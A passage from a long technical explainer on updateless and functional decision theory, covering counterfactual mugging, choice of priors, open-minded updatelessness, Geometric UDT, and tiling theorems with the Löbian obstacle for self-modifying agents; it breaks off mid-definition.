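Both formulas require the agent to suppose something about its own policy, but they don't specify how. One way is to treat the supposition as evidence, as EDT does. The agent conditions its prior on the statement that its program outputs a on input o, which also changes the probability of every correlated fact. According to LessWrong, UDT takes this approach to consequences.

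The alternative is to use a counterfactual about what would be different if the program gave that output. *Functional decision theory* (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed in 2017, does this. Its formula looks like that of UDT 1.0, except that it sets the program's output by intervention instead of conditioning on it. The agent draws a graph like the one CDT uses, but adds a node for the output of its decision procedure. It cuts the links into that node, sets its value, and traces the effects. Omega's prediction changes along with the agent's action because both depend on the same procedure. According to a remark by Soares quoted on LessWrong, Dai doesn't endorse this emphasis on causal graphs and would prefer an account based on conditioning.

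The two readings agree about counterfactual mugging but can disagree elsewhere, so refusing to update does not settle the dispute between CDT and EDT. In Yudkowsky's chewing-gum case, the agent observes nothing before it chooses, so UDT 1.0 on the evidential reading is the same as EDT. The agent declines the gum if its prior treats its own chewing as a sign of the harmful gene. On the counterfactual reading, it chews the gum because its decision procedure does not influence its genes.

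Each reading also has trouble with the fact that a deterministic program can give only one output for a given input. If the program pays, "this program refuses" is false in the same way as a wrong answer to a sum, and a defender of the reading has to explain what would follow if it were true. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a defence of FDT, acknowledges that the theory needs a substantial account of such suppositions, and of when two algorithms are similar enough to be treated as one. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* gives the supposition its own mathematical symbol, without claiming that its meaning is clear. It also cites an argument that no probability function could represent such a supposition, since every probability function assigns certainty to all logical facts and their consequences.

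That argument counts against the evidential reading too. An agent with ordinary probabilities would give zero probability to every output except its actual one, and it can't condition on something with zero probability. It needs *computational uncertainty*, that is, uncertainty about facts that follow from what it knows but that it has not yet worked out. Dai's original statement simply assumes that the agent has a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that supplies the right beliefs. McAllister represents this as a function M. For an input X and a possible output Y, M gives a probability to each sequence E of histories that the programs making up the world might produce. The value of the output is then

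EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

where the sum runs over all the sequences. The formula tells the agent what to do with M but not where to get it. Dai still listed the choice between conditioning and counterfactuals as an unsolved problem in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023).

### What the utility function covers

In Dai's statement, utility depends on complete histories of the world, or of several possible worlds, rather than on what the agent will experience from now on. The agent in counterfactual mugging can therefore care about the $100 on the tails branch even after it has seen heads.

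Self-centred values, which refer to "me", "here" or "now" and are often called *indexical*, don't fit this form easily. Dai argues that they are not reflectively consistent, and gives an example in a comment on his post *Where do selfish values come from?*. An egoist is about to be copied, and one of the copies will then choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy. Before the copying, the egoist wants that copy to choose the 2 units, since both copies will be its future selves. But if the copy is the same kind of egoist, it will take the 1 unit. The original therefore has a reason to become a different kind of agent before it is copied.

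The post describes three ways to build a selfish agent:

- Its utility depends on its own perceptions. Once it has seen heads, it will never perceive the $100 on tails, so it refuses to pay Omega.
- Its utility depends on the world and includes a fixed, detailed description of the individual it favours. Its values stay the same as it learns.
- It uses a version of UDT and begins by caring about everyone, but after each observation it stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same one.

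The last agent also refuses to pay, even though it keeps its prior. After seeing heads, it no longer cares about the version of itself on the tails branch, so the $100 there is worth nothing to it. Changing its values had the same effect as updating its beliefs. An updateless agent therefore has to keep its utility function fixed as well as its probabilities.

UDT avoids the inconsistency by assuming that the agent values whole worlds. In the copying example, a world in which a copy gets 2 units is better than one in which a copy gets 1, both before and after the copying. But Dai puts "solves" in quotation marks when he describes this, because people do seem to have indexical values and UDT only assumes them away. People also aren't born with detailed descriptions of themselves that would let them favour one individual in the fixed way.

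One reader suggested that a pointer could replace a description, much as a stored position in a file locates the right data as long as it stays on the same computer. That seems right for ordinary life, but after the copying, each copy's pointer would refer to a different individual, and the conflict would return.

It isn't obvious what someone with self-centred values should do about this. An AI of the third kind would judge by its present values and freeze them. A person might instead decide that letting observations change their values was a mistake, and try to restore their earlier values. Dai notes that going all the way back would leave them with no selfishness.

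### The cost of choosing everything at once

UDT 1.1 avoids coordination failures by making every future choice in one computation, which grows extremely fast with the number of steps. Suppose an agent makes one of two observations at each step and then takes one of two actions. A policy has to specify an action for every sequence of observations the agent might have made so far.

| Steps | Sequences that need an action | Policies to compare |
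|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 14 | 16,384 |
| 5 | 62 | about 4.6 × 10^18 |
| 10 | 2,046 | about 8 × 10^615 |

Over five steps, UDT 1.0 compares two actions at each of the five points it actually reaches, for a total of ten evaluations. Each may be hard because it requires guessing the rest of the policy, but their number stays small.

*UDT1.01* calculates that checking every policy takes double-exponential time, meaning the exponent itself grows exponentially with the number of steps. It also argues that no general shortcut exists, because for any policy, some possible world rewards the agent only if it follows exactly that policy. Without further assumptions about the world, the agent can't safely skip any policy, so a practical version would have to restrict the kinds of world it considers.

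Demski and colleagues conclude that nobody could build a powerful agent this way, because realistic agents have to do new thinking when they reach a situation. This also makes UDT 1.1 a poor fit for the Vingean principle, which requires that an agent be able to trust a successor whose specific actions it cannot predict.

Dai has sketched another possibility, UDT2, in which the agent chooses a program to turn itself into and how long to think before doing so. In the problem of the numbered copies, each copy could become the program "A if my number is 1, otherwise B" without ignoring its number while it decides. Dai has not found a precise formulation and says he isn't very happy with the idea. UDT2 also solves that problem only if each copy believes that choosing a program makes the other copy more likely to choose the same one, which is the kind of belief that UDT 1.0 may lack.

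## How to choose the prior and the evidence to act on

An updating agent that starts with poor beliefs can correct them as evidence comes in, but an updateless agent keeps scoring its policies by its prior no matter what it observes. A mistake in the prior can therefore affect its choices for as long as it runs.

In many problems the mistake is harmless, because an updateless agent chooses as if it had updated whenever its action has no effect on other branches. The mistake matters when the agent believes its action also affects another branch, because the agent then weighs the two branches by their prior probabilities.

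### A mistake that evidence doesn't correct

Demski (2024), in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, imagines an agent whose prior gives equal chances to living on Earth and living in Lizard World. The lizards value updating for its own sake and reward anyone whose policy matches an updating agent's. Suppose the agent meets Omega on Earth, with stakes of $10 and $100, and the lizards would pay R dollars to an agent whose policy is to refuse. By the prior, paying is worth 0.5 × $45 and refusing is worth 0.5 × R, so the agent refuses if R is above $45.

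Decades on Earth without a single lizard would not change this, because the agent still uses its prior of 0.5. A lower prior only raises the reward needed to make the agent refuse. If the agent gives Lizard World a one-in-a-million chance, it refuses for any reward above about $45 million.

The claim that UDT pays in counterfactual mugging therefore assumes that nothing else in the prior interferes. Demski considers this a large assumption, since an agent that has to learn what world it is in needs a broad prior. His example is the Solomonoff distribution, which spreads probability over all computable hypotheses and so gives many strange worlds non-negligible probability.

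A reader commented on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* that updating agents have the same trouble, since one might believe in a god who never shows himself but rewards people after death for not eating apples. Demski replied that UDT has this problem as well as the lizard problem, and that the lizard problem is harder to deal with. If the hidden god existed, the agent would see exactly what it does see, so evidence can't count against him. Lizard World, however, predicts lizards, so an updating agent on Earth would soon dismiss it.

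### Paying forever on one coin flip

Demski opens his essay with a case in which the prior is accurate but the agent may still look foolish. Omega offers the mugging at Nesov's original stakes of $100 and $10,000. The agent loses the coin flip and pays. A week later Omega asks again, based on the same flip. It says that it will come every week forever, and that if the coin had landed the other way, it would have paid the agent $10,000 for each week in which it predicted the agent would pay here.

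Suppose the agent discounts exponentially, which keeps the total finite. A single payment at these stakes is worth $4,950 under the prior, so a plan to pay t weeks from now adds k^t × $4,950 to the policy's value, where k is the weekly discount factor. This amount is positive for every week, whatever the agent does in the other weeks, so the best policy is to pay every time. The agent still has the same reason to pay after a hundred weeks, when it has handed over $10,000 because of a flip it knows it lost.

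Demski expects many readers to become less willing to pay as the weeks go by, and even less willing if Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin. One commenter would pay every week in the coin version but never in the pi version, because a world in which pi had a different digit would contradict itself. Another pointed out that the repetition changes little, since Omega could have come once and asked for a recurring payment. That seems right, because repeating the bargain multiplies the cost and the benefit by the same factor, so anyone who agrees to the first payment needs another reason to refuse the hundredth. Demski later agreed that the example persuades only people who already share his intuition, and that Lizard World is a better example.

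### When an updateless agent uses evidence

The agent can still use what it sees. Demski and colleagues describe a mugging in which Omega picks a coin's bias uniformly at random, then shows the agent several demonstration flips before the official one. As before, Omega asks for $10 on heads and may pay $100 on tails. Whether the agent should use the demonstration flips depends on how Omega makes its prediction.

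In Version A, Omega considers only what the agent would do after the particular demonstration flips it saw. Let p be the probability of heads on the official flip, given those demonstrations. A policy of paying after that record of flips gains $100 with probability 1 − p and loses $10 with probability p. It is therefore worth adopting if

100 × (1 − p) > 10 × p

which simplifies to 100 > 110 × p, or p < 10/11. The prior probability of seeing that record multiplies both sides and drops out.

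If the agent has seen h heads in n demonstrations, the uniform prior over biases gives p = (h + 1) / (n + 2). With ten demonstrations, the agent refuses only if all ten are heads.

| Heads in ten demonstrations | p | Value of a policy of paying after this record |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6/12 | $45.00 |
| 8 | 9/12 | $17.50 |
| 9 | 10/12 | $8.33 |
| 10 | 11/12 | −$0.83 |

As in the original mugging, the agent leaves the result of the official flip itself out of the calculation.

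In Version B, Omega averages over every record of flips the agent might have seen and pays $100 with probability F, the total probability that an agent whose coin landed heads would hand over the money. The policy is worth 0.5 × $100 × F − 0.5 × $10 × F = $45 × F. This is highest when F = 1, so the agent should pay regardless of what the demonstrations showed, even after ten heads in a row. Refusing after one record would lower the chance that Omega pays on branches with other records.

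Demski and colleagues conclude that UDT 1.1 acts on a piece of information exactly when Omega takes that information into account. The agent doesn't need a separate rule about which evidence to use, as long as its prior describes Omega correctly.

That proviso is hard to meet for an agent that is uncertain about mathematics. Before the agent has had time to think, its beliefs about which statements imply which others may be almost arbitrary, and Demski and colleagues call such a prior "terrible". They want the agent to act as if it had updated whenever that is advantageous, but they don't yet know how to ensure this. Part of the difficulty is that when an agent changes its mind by thinking, it isn't obvious what it has observed.

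### Updating late

A simple compromise is to update on everything after a delay. In Demski's version, which he calls *Eventual Learning*, the agent at time t follows UDT with the beliefs it would have had at an earlier time f(t), where f(t) grows without limit. The prior used at time t leaves out observations made after f(t), but every observation eventually enters it.

With a delay of 52 weeks, the agent in the repeated mugging pays 52 times and then stops. If Omega used a new coin every week, the agent would keep paying, because it would never have updated on the latest flip. Demski wants an agent to behave this way, but his definition doesn't guarantee it, since an agent with no delay also satisfies it.

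An earlier self would want to prevent the change, and would bind itself to keep paying if it could. Ignoring the discount, 52 payments are worth $257,400 under the original prior, and the agent gives up another $4,950 each later week it refuses.

Demski also states a stricter condition, *Learning-UDT*, that would remove this conflict. For every stage of learning, there must be a time after which all the agent's decisions are optimal according to the beliefs it had at that stage. The original prior counts as a stage, so in the long run the same actions must be optimal according to the prior and all later beliefs. No agent can meet this condition in the repeated mugging, because paying is always optimal according to the prior, while refusing is always optimal according to the beliefs updated on the coin.

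The condition can be met only if the links between branches are limited. Demski compares this to a standard assumption in learning theory, that the world contains no deadly traps. Without that assumption, an agent can't safely explore. An imaginary critic in the essay replies that anyone who builds such a limit into the prior must explain why the limit holds in reality, or else they are recommending a delusion. Demski concedes that such links are possible in reality. He leaves open whether any prior is both broad enough to learn from and free of these traps.

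### Revising a prior that left something out

In LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, the term covers approaches that allow some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) originally proposed the idea in *Open-minded updatelessness*. They were concerned with agents that have never thought of some possibility, and so have no probability to update for it.

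Their example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers drive towards each other and each can dare or swerve. Alice moves second, after seeing the other driver's move. The other driver normally predicts her policy perfectly and picks his best response. Alice gets 0 if he swerves and she dares, −1 if he dares and she swerves, and −10 if they crash. Against this predictor, her best policy is to dare whatever he does, because he will foresee it and swerve.

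Now suppose that he might be "crazy" and dare regardless. Let c be her prior probability that he is. If she always dares, her expected payoff is −10c. If her policy is to swerve when he dares, both kinds of driver will dare, and she gets −1. She should therefore plan to swerve if c is above 1/10.

Alice hasn't thought of crazy drivers when the game begins, and she adopts a policy of always daring. Then she sees the other driver dare, and the possibility occurs to her. If she is *closed-minded*, she ignores it, dares and crashes. If she is *open-minded*, she asks what prior she should have had at the start, given everything she can now conceive of, and follows the policy that is best under this new prior.

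She still doesn't update on having seen him dare. That observation affects her choice only by prompting her to consider the new possibility and change her prior. If she decides that c should have been 1/2, always daring is worth −5, so she swerves. If she decides on 1/20, always daring is worth −0.5, which is better than the −1 for swerving. She therefore dares, even though only a crazy driver would have dared against that policy, so a crash is now certain.

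Much therefore depends on where the new number comes from. One popular rule, *reverse Bayesianism*, keeps the ratios between the old probabilities the same. If Alice thought one hypothesis twice as likely as another, their probabilities might go from 2/3 and 1/3 to 0.4 and 0.2. The rule doesn't say what probability to give the new hypothesis, and critics argue that discovering it can be evidence about the old ones. Pettigrew (2022), in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows*, finds that rationality constrains how an agent responds to new awareness much less than how it responds to new evidence. In Chicken, two reasonable people could put c on opposite sides of 1/10.

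Open-mindedness can also make an agent exploitable. If Alice would settle on a c above 1/10, a normal driver can foresee that daring will make her think of crazy drivers and swerve. He therefore dares, and she gets −1 instead of 0. Macé and colleagues consider a variant that returns to the old policy whenever revising it would expose the agent to this kind of exploitation, but they prefer the exploitable version. With c at 1/2, the variant has an expected value of −5 by Alice's own revised prior, compared with −1 for swerving.

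Whether an earlier self would want to stop the revision depends on what it can foresee. Before the idea of a crazy driver occurs to her, Alice values always daring at 0. If she knew that the other driver could provoke a future thought that would make her swerve, she would have a reason to close her mind. Macé and colleagues add that an agent might also close its mind because staying open-minded could take more computation, or because it fears being led to beliefs that it now rejects.

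#### Learning which prior is right

Demski's defence extends the idea from missing possibilities to doubts about the prior itself. He imagines designers who know exactly what an AI system should value and can make it follow UDT, but still have to choose its prior. They want to give it the human prior, which they have narrowed down to two candidates, and the system will be able to work out which is correct. If it treats the two as equally likely and never updates, it may bring about an outcome that is catastrophic according to the correct one. The designers should therefore want it to update on which prior is correct. Demski thinks people are in the same position with their own prior, because they are still finding out which one they endorse.

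Demski imagines a critic who says that an agent has no choice but to trust its own prior. He answers that Alice can think Bob's beliefs are more accurate than hers without knowing what they are, and can think the same of her own later beliefs. The critic replies that Alice would then update on Bob's beliefs when she learned them, so she would need no special procedure for changing priors. That works only if her prior already covers all the beliefs Bob might have. Demski doubts that it can, since Bob's beliefs may be as extensive and detailed as her own.

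In this case an earlier self wants to prevent the change if it is sure of its present prior, but not if it expects its later prior to be better. One of the 2023 proposal's authors noted in the comments that the original idea also allowed an agent to revise its prior by reflecting on how priors should be set.

### Deferring to the right earlier self

In 2024, a researcher writing as Diffractor proposed UDT 1.01, which addresses the question of whose beliefs the agent should use for each effect of its action. An agent can plan in advance for some observations, as the trader does for the forecast, but not for every estimate it will reach by thinking, because making a good plan requires much of that thinking. Adding those estimates to the plan gives it more things to estimate.

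There is a general reason to let the later self decide. For an uncertain fact x and a choice y with payoff f(x, y),

max over y of E(f(x, y)) ≤ E(max over y of f(x, y))

The left side is the value of choosing before learning x, and the right side is the value of choosing afterwards. The trader gets 6 if she commits to one pitch and would get more if she could learn the weather first. The inequality assumes that the probabilities of x don't depend on the choice, so it can fail when somebody predicts the choice.

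UDT 1.01 keeps the benefit of waiting by treating different effects differently:

- For effects on its own future, the agent uses its present beliefs.
- For effects on the past, such as whether a driver rescued it, the agent uses the beliefs of the earlier self whose situation its action affects.
- For effects on branches that didn't happen, the agent uses the beliefs of its most recent self that didn't yet know which branch it would be on.
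- A further term corrects for mistakes that an earlier self could have predicted the later one would make.

After Omega's coin lands heads, the agent therefore decides whether to hand over the $100 using the beliefs it held just before the toss, and it pays. Those beliefs already reflect anything it had learned by then. The agent can still depart from them if the present consequences turn out to be far more serious than its earlier self expected.

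The earlier self has little reason to object to this arrangement. Letting the later self think leaves it worse off only if it expects the later estimates to be predictably wrong, or if an early commitment would affect other agents in a way that a later decision wouldn't. The last term accounts for both cases. But Diffractor's argument for the rule needs assumptions that its author calls concerningly strong, and the rule doesn't yet work with logical induction, the leading formal model of computational uncertainty.

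### Bargaining between hypotheses

Demski's 2024 essay suggests treating the branches as parties to a bargain. In one example, Omega will come five times and the agent has $500. The agent multiplies the two branches' final wealth instead of averaging it. The Nash bargaining solution also uses a product when a failed negotiation would leave both sides with nothing.

| Times the agent pays | Wealth if it lost the flip | Wealth if it won the flip | Product |
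|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $400 | $10,500 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $300 | $20,500 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $200 | $30,500 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $100 | $40,500 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $0 | $50,500 | 0 |

The agent pays twice and then refuses. An ordinary average would have it pay all five times.

In *Geometric UDT*, Demski (2025) turns this into a general rule. His motivating case is a powerful AI system whose designers think human values are equally likely to be all about rainbows or all about puppies. The system will find out which within seconds. Filling a world with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. The system's best policy depends on whether human values extend to the world that turned out not to be real.

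| Policy | Expected value if people care only about their own world | Expected value if they care equally about both |
|---|---|---|
| Make what people turn out to value | 95 | 95 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Make the opposite of what people value | 0 | 95 |

In the first column, an updateless system learns what people want and provides it. In the second, it makes rainbows even after discovering that people value only puppies.

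Geometric UDT begins with a fallback, which is whatever an updating agent would do. It then picks the policy π that maximizes the product, over all hypotheses H, of

E(u | π, H) − E(u | fallback, H)

Each factor is the amount that hypothesis gains over the fallback, and no hypothesis may lose. Without that rule, as a commenter noticed, two losses would multiply to a positive number. In the second column, making more rainbows means making fewer puppies, so neither hypothesis can gain unless the other loses. The system therefore stays with the fallback and makes what people value.

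A trade could benefit both hypotheses if each product were easier to make in the other world. For example, if the puppy world could produce rainbows worth 180 and the rainbow world could produce puppies worth 200, trading would raise the value for the puppy hypothesis from 90 to 200 and for the rainbow hypothesis from 100 to 180. Geometric UDT would therefore make the trade, but an updating system would not.

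The system updates when it works out the fallback, but it commits to the bargain before it learns which hypothesis is true. Demski describes the result as UDT with a "fair" prior in place of the agent's "honest" one. In the example, the fair prior gives puppies a probability of 10/19, just enough to remove the advantage of rainbows. An earlier self that uses its honest prior would want to prevent the bargain, because it values always making rainbows at 100 and the bargain at 95.

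One commenter thought that this self would be right. The commenter argued that if people care equally about both worlds whatever their values are, it doesn't matter which world is real, and the system should make rainbows because they take fewer resources. Demski replied that he wanted a guarantee in terms of people's true values, whatever those are. His rule guarantees that people do no worse than with an updating system, but they can still do worse than with UDT, since people who truly value rainbows would get 200 from the rainbow policy and only 100 from the bargain.

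The rule also fails when two hypotheses have exactly opposite values. No policy benefits both, so the product is always zero and the rule can't choose among policies that would benefit the other hypotheses. Demski expects such opposites to be common among hypotheses that come from machine learning. The result also depends on how the agent divides its prior. In a single counterfactual mugging, the agent pays if heads and tails belong to one hypothesis. If they are separate hypotheses, it refuses, because paying is a pure loss under the hypothesis in which it is asked to pay.

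### Learning against commitment

Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on updatelessness about mathematics, doubts that any of these schemes can avoid a trade-off. An agent that lets its actions depend on a fact can respond well when the fact matters. But other agents can exploit that dependence, and the agent may lose the benefits of cooperating with versions of itself on other branches.

He applies this to mathematical facts as well as coin flips. Suppose Omega bases a mugging on whether the trillionth digit of pi is even. An agent that doesn't know the digit cares about what happens in both cases and wants to pay if asked. Once it has worked out the digit and updated on it, it no longer wants to pay. But it can't avoid learning mathematics altogether, because it needs mathematics for nearly everything else it does.

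The same trade-off can make agents race to commit. Suppose two drivers in Chicken each think the other will give way to a firm commitment with probability 0.95. By that prior, committing to dare is worth −10 × 0.05 = −0.5, and swerving is worth −1. Each driver commits before learning more about the other, because the new information might make it back down, and they crash.

Yudkowsky holds that an updateless agent has no reason to avoid information. When such an agent learns something, it does what its past self would have wanted it to do in that case. It can work out the digit of pi, use it to answer a quiz question, and still pay Omega.

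Judged by the prior, an extra observation can't make the agent's best policy worth less, because every policy that ignores the observation is still available. The exception is a world in which someone punishes the agent for making the observation.

Soto accepts this and says that his trade-off concerns which actions should depend on which facts. The agent has to use its prior to decide that, and with a poor prior it can decide badly. Judged by its own prior, the agent that fears the lizards is never worse off for learning something, but on Earth it still turns down a policy worth $45. Agents with different priors may also adopt policies that clash, as the two drivers do.

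Some people, including a reviewer of Demski's essay, would have an agent learn freely about logic but stay updateless about physics. Such an agent has no reason to avoid thinking, but it refuses to pay Omega when Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin flip. Soto doubts that the boundary between logic and physics is sharp, and he sees no guarantee that other agents won't exploit those who respect it.

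Demski hopes for a compromise in which an agent pays on some of Omega's visits and not on others. Soto replies that on any single visit, the agent still either acts on what it knows or doesn't. He thinks no general formula can separate safe updates from unsafe ones, and would rather study which updates are safe for human priors in the real world.

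## How to prove that an updateless agent has no reason to modify itself

An updateless agent does what it would earlier have wanted to commit to, so it seems to have no use for commitments. For example, an agent that updates may want to threaten retaliation against anyone who attacks it, but once someone has attacked, retaliating only adds to its losses. It would therefore like a device that retaliates automatically. An updateless agent shouldn't need the device, because it would carry out the threat anyway if that was part of the best policy according to its prior.

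Demski and colleagues share this intuition, but when they wrote *Understanding Trust* they knew of no published theorem proving it. The intuition also fails in at least one case. UDT 1.0 never updates, but it would still edit its own code in the two-button problem.

A *tiling theorem* proves the intuition that an agent has no reason to modify itself. It has to specify how the agent decides, which modifications are available to it and what kinds of problem it may face. It then has to show that, for every available modification, the agent can do at least as well by its own standard without modifying itself. The proof usually has to cover the agent's whole design, because whether the agent keeps one property usually depends on whether it keeps others. For example, a proof that an agent will keep its ban on deleting files might assume that the agent also keeps maximising expected utility. If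 the agent has a reason to stop maximising, the proof no longer applies.

The same kind of theorem could cover trust between two different agents. Demski and colleagues want to know when people can justifiably trust an AI system, and when an AI system would let people correct it or shut it down. They say tiling theorems are still a long way from yielding practical advice on either question.

### Agents that act only on proofs

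Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff made the first attempt in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. Their agent reasons in a formal theory T, a set of axioms and rules of proof strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. It takes an action only if it has proved in T that the action is safe, meaning that the action either achieves the agent's goal or changes nothing that matters.

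Imagine that such an agent controls the gates of a dam and is considering whether to build a faster successor, which would follow the same rule and use the same theory. Before building it, the agent has to prove that whatever the successor does will be safe. The argument looks easy:

1. The successor will act only if it has proved in T that its action is safe.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. Therefore, whatever the successor does will be safe.

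The agent can prove the first statement by inspecting the successor's code. It can't prove the second, because of Löb's theorem. The theorem is that, for any statement φ, if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T proves φ. For example, the agent can infer "gate 3 is safe to open" from the mere existence of a proof only if it can already prove that statement in T.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. Suppose T proves □φ → φ, where □φ means "T proves φ". Logicians have a standard method for constructing a sentence L that T proves equivalent to □L → φ, or "if T proves L, then φ".

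1. Suppose T proves L. Then T also proves □L → φ, because the two are equivalent.
2. T can verify its own proofs, so if it proves L, it also proves □L.
3. From □L → φ and □L, T proves φ. So if T proves L, it proves φ. T can carry out this reasoning about itself, and it therefore proves □L → □φ.
4. By assumption, T proves □φ → φ. Putting this together with step 3, T proves □L → φ.
5. That statement is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
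6. By step 2, T then proves □L, and step 4 gives φ.

The argument works even if φ is false. If T proved "if T proves φ, then φ" for every statement φ, it would therefore prove every statement, including 0 = 1. When φ is "0 = 1", the conditional amounts to the claim that T is consistent, so T can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* states for sufficiently strong mathematical theories.

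The agent could avoid the *Löbian obstacle* by giving its successor a weaker theory. An agent that uses T plus the assumption that T's proofs are reliable can approve a successor that uses T. But each generation must then be weaker than the one before, and an agent that starts with ten such assumptions stacked on T can approve only ten generations. The agent could also prove in advance that each of its successor's possible actions is safe, but then it would have to do the successor's thinking itself.

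Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found some technical ways around the obstacle, each with a drawback. In one, every successor's theory is as strong as T, but the agent also comes to believe that the standard axioms of set theory contradict each other. In another, they add an unspecified number k to the theory. The agent trusts a proof only if k is above zero, and k drops by one each time it does so. Seen from outside the theory, k can be as large as one likes, but the agent can't prove that k won't reach zero. It is also unclear what k would mean to an agent that believed the theory.

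Limiting the agent's memory and computing time doesn't remove the obstacle by itself. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem that applies to systems with such limits.

### Why probabilities avoid the obstacle

Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't carry over to agents that reason with probabilities. If "φ has a probability of at least 0.9" replaced "T proves φ", the theorem would be that if a system can prove "if φ has a probability of at least 0.9, then φ", it can prove φ.

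This is false, and "0 = 1" is a counterexample. The system can prove that 0 is not equal to 1 and that it assigns this fact a probability above 0.9. If it knows that the probabilities of a statement and its opposite add up to 1, it can then prove that "0 = 1" has a probability below 0.1. A conditional is true whenever its first half is false, so the system can prove "if '0 = 1' has a probability of at least 0.9, then 0 = 1" without proving that 0 = 1.

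An agent that relies only on proofs can't reason the same way. It would need to prove that T never proves 0 = 1, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

The steps of Löb's proof also break down. In step 2, a theory that proves L can prove that it does so. But a system of probabilities that gives L a probability of at least 0.9 can be nearly certain only that this probability is at least 0.9 minus some margin, which can be as small as you like but not zero. So the system can show only that φ follows when the probability of L is slightly above the threshold that L mentions. This is slightly weaker than what L asserts, so step 5 fails.

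Removing an obstacle doesn't prove that agents tile. In *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a 2013 post on a system that can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, Yudkowsky warned that the Löbian obstacle wasn't yet resolved. Researchers still needed a version of the theory that a computer could run, and a worked account of a self-modifying agent that used it. Armstrong didn't prove a tiling theorem either.

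Demski and colleagues try to prove that an updateless agent that maximises expected utility has no reason to modify itself, though they call their results mathematical sketches. Such an agent only has to find that modifying itself has no higher expected utility than leaving itself alone, without proving that everything its successor does will be safe.

### What a modification changes

Suppose Omega has explained the $10 and $100 version of counterfactual mugging to an agent, but hasn't yet scanned the agent or tossed the coin. The agent can wait, bind itself to pay if asked, or pretend to bind itself. Binding is a self-modifying action that forces one policy-point, which pairs being asked after heads with paying. Pretending is the look-alike of binding and forces no policy-points.

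To compare policies that contain modifications with policies that don't, Demski and colleagues define the *effective policy* of a policy π, written eff(π). You can find it as follows:

1. Pick an observation at which π prescribes a self-modifying action.
2. Replace that action with its look-alike.
3. At each observation on the action's list, replace whatever π prescribes with the forced action.
4. Repeat until no self-modifying actions are left.

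The effective policy produces the same outward behaviour as π without self-modification. Applying the procedure to it again changes nothing, so eff(eff(π)) = eff(π). The agent in the mugging has six policies. The last column gives each policy's value under the prior, assuming Omega predicts what the agent will actually do when asked.

| Before the toss | If asked | Effective policy | Value by the prior |
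|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Pay | Wait, then pay | $45 |
| Wait | Refuse | Wait, then refuse | $0 |
| Pretend to bind | Pay | Pretend, then pay | $45 |
| Pretend to bind | Refuse | Pretend, then refuse | $0 |
| Bind | Pay | Pretend, then pay | $45 |
| Bind | Refuse | Pretend, then pay | $45 |

In the last row, the policy prescribes refusing, but the agent never refuses because binding overwrites that entry.

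The procedure must always stop, and it must give the same result whichever modification it handles first. A decision problem therefore can't contain two modifications that trigger each other forever, or two that could both apply but force different actions at the same observation. A modification also can't effectively change an action the agent has already taken. The formulas don't mention time or causes, so whoever sets up the problem has to exclude these cases.

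The formalism also leaves out some modifications that a real program might make. It assumes that every modification works and that none depends on the agent's existing policy. For example, it allows an edit that forces "pay", but not one that reverses whatever the agent would otherwise have done.

### A theorem for UDT 1.1

Every agent would modify itself in some possible world, because someone could reward it for doing so. If Omega could tell real rewrites from pretended ones and paid a $1 bonus for real ones, binding would be worth $46, and UDT 1.1 would bind itself. A tiling theorem therefore needs a *fairness assumption*, which excludes payoffs that depend on how the agent decides rather than on what it does. Demski and colleagues say it would be fair to punish agents for walking east, because any agent can walk in another direction, but not for being written in C++ instead of Python.

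Their first version is called *Policy Fairness*. For any two policies π₁ and π₂,

if eff(π₁) = eff(π₂), then E(u | π\* = π₁) = E(u | π\* = π₂)

Under Policy Fairness, two policies that lead to the same outward behaviour have the same expected utility. The mugging meets this condition, because the last two policies in the table share an effective policy with "pretend, then pay", and all three are worth $45. The expectations come from the agent's prior, so whether the condition holds depends on what the agent believes. It fails if the agent wrongly believes that someone will pay it to rewrite itself.

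Fairness allows others to respond to a commitment they can see. For example, a driver might rescue a traveller because he watched her sign away her savings. He would have responded the same way to an act that only looked like signing, so when we compare signing with its look-alike, both options include the reward for being seen to sign.

**Theorem 1.** Under Policy Fairness, UDT 1.1 does not strictly prefer any self-modifying policy.

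*Proof.* Take any policy π that contains a self-modifying action. Its effective policy, eff(π), contains none, and UDT 1.1 can choose it. Since eff(eff(π)) = eff(π), the two policies have the same effective policy, so by Policy Fairness they have the same expected utility. So for every self-modifying policy, there is a policy without self-modification that is just as good.

The proof is correct, but Demski and colleagues find it unsatisfying. UDT 1.1 picks every entry of its policy in one calculation, so the agent never makes one decision while trusting itself to make another. Repeating the calculation at each decision wouldn't help, because the agent still wouldn't be reasoning about how it decides at other times.

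Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had already set a higher standard, the *Vingean principle*, which requires the earlier agent to trust the later one based on general facts about it, without predicting what it will do. An agent that could foresee all its successor's decisions would gain little by building a more capable successor. Theorem 1 doesn't show how an agent could trust a successor whose decisions it can't foresee. UDT 1.0 is a more promising subject because it chooses its response to one observation while unsure how it will respond to others.

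### A theorem for UDT 1.0 that assumes too much

Theorem 1 does not extend to UDT 1.0 as it stands, because the two-button problem is fair and UDT 1.0 can still want to rewrite itself there. To exclude such cases, Demski and colleagues add an assumption called *Policy Coordination*. Let P be the policy that the agent will in fact follow, written out entry by entry. The assumption is that for any policy π,

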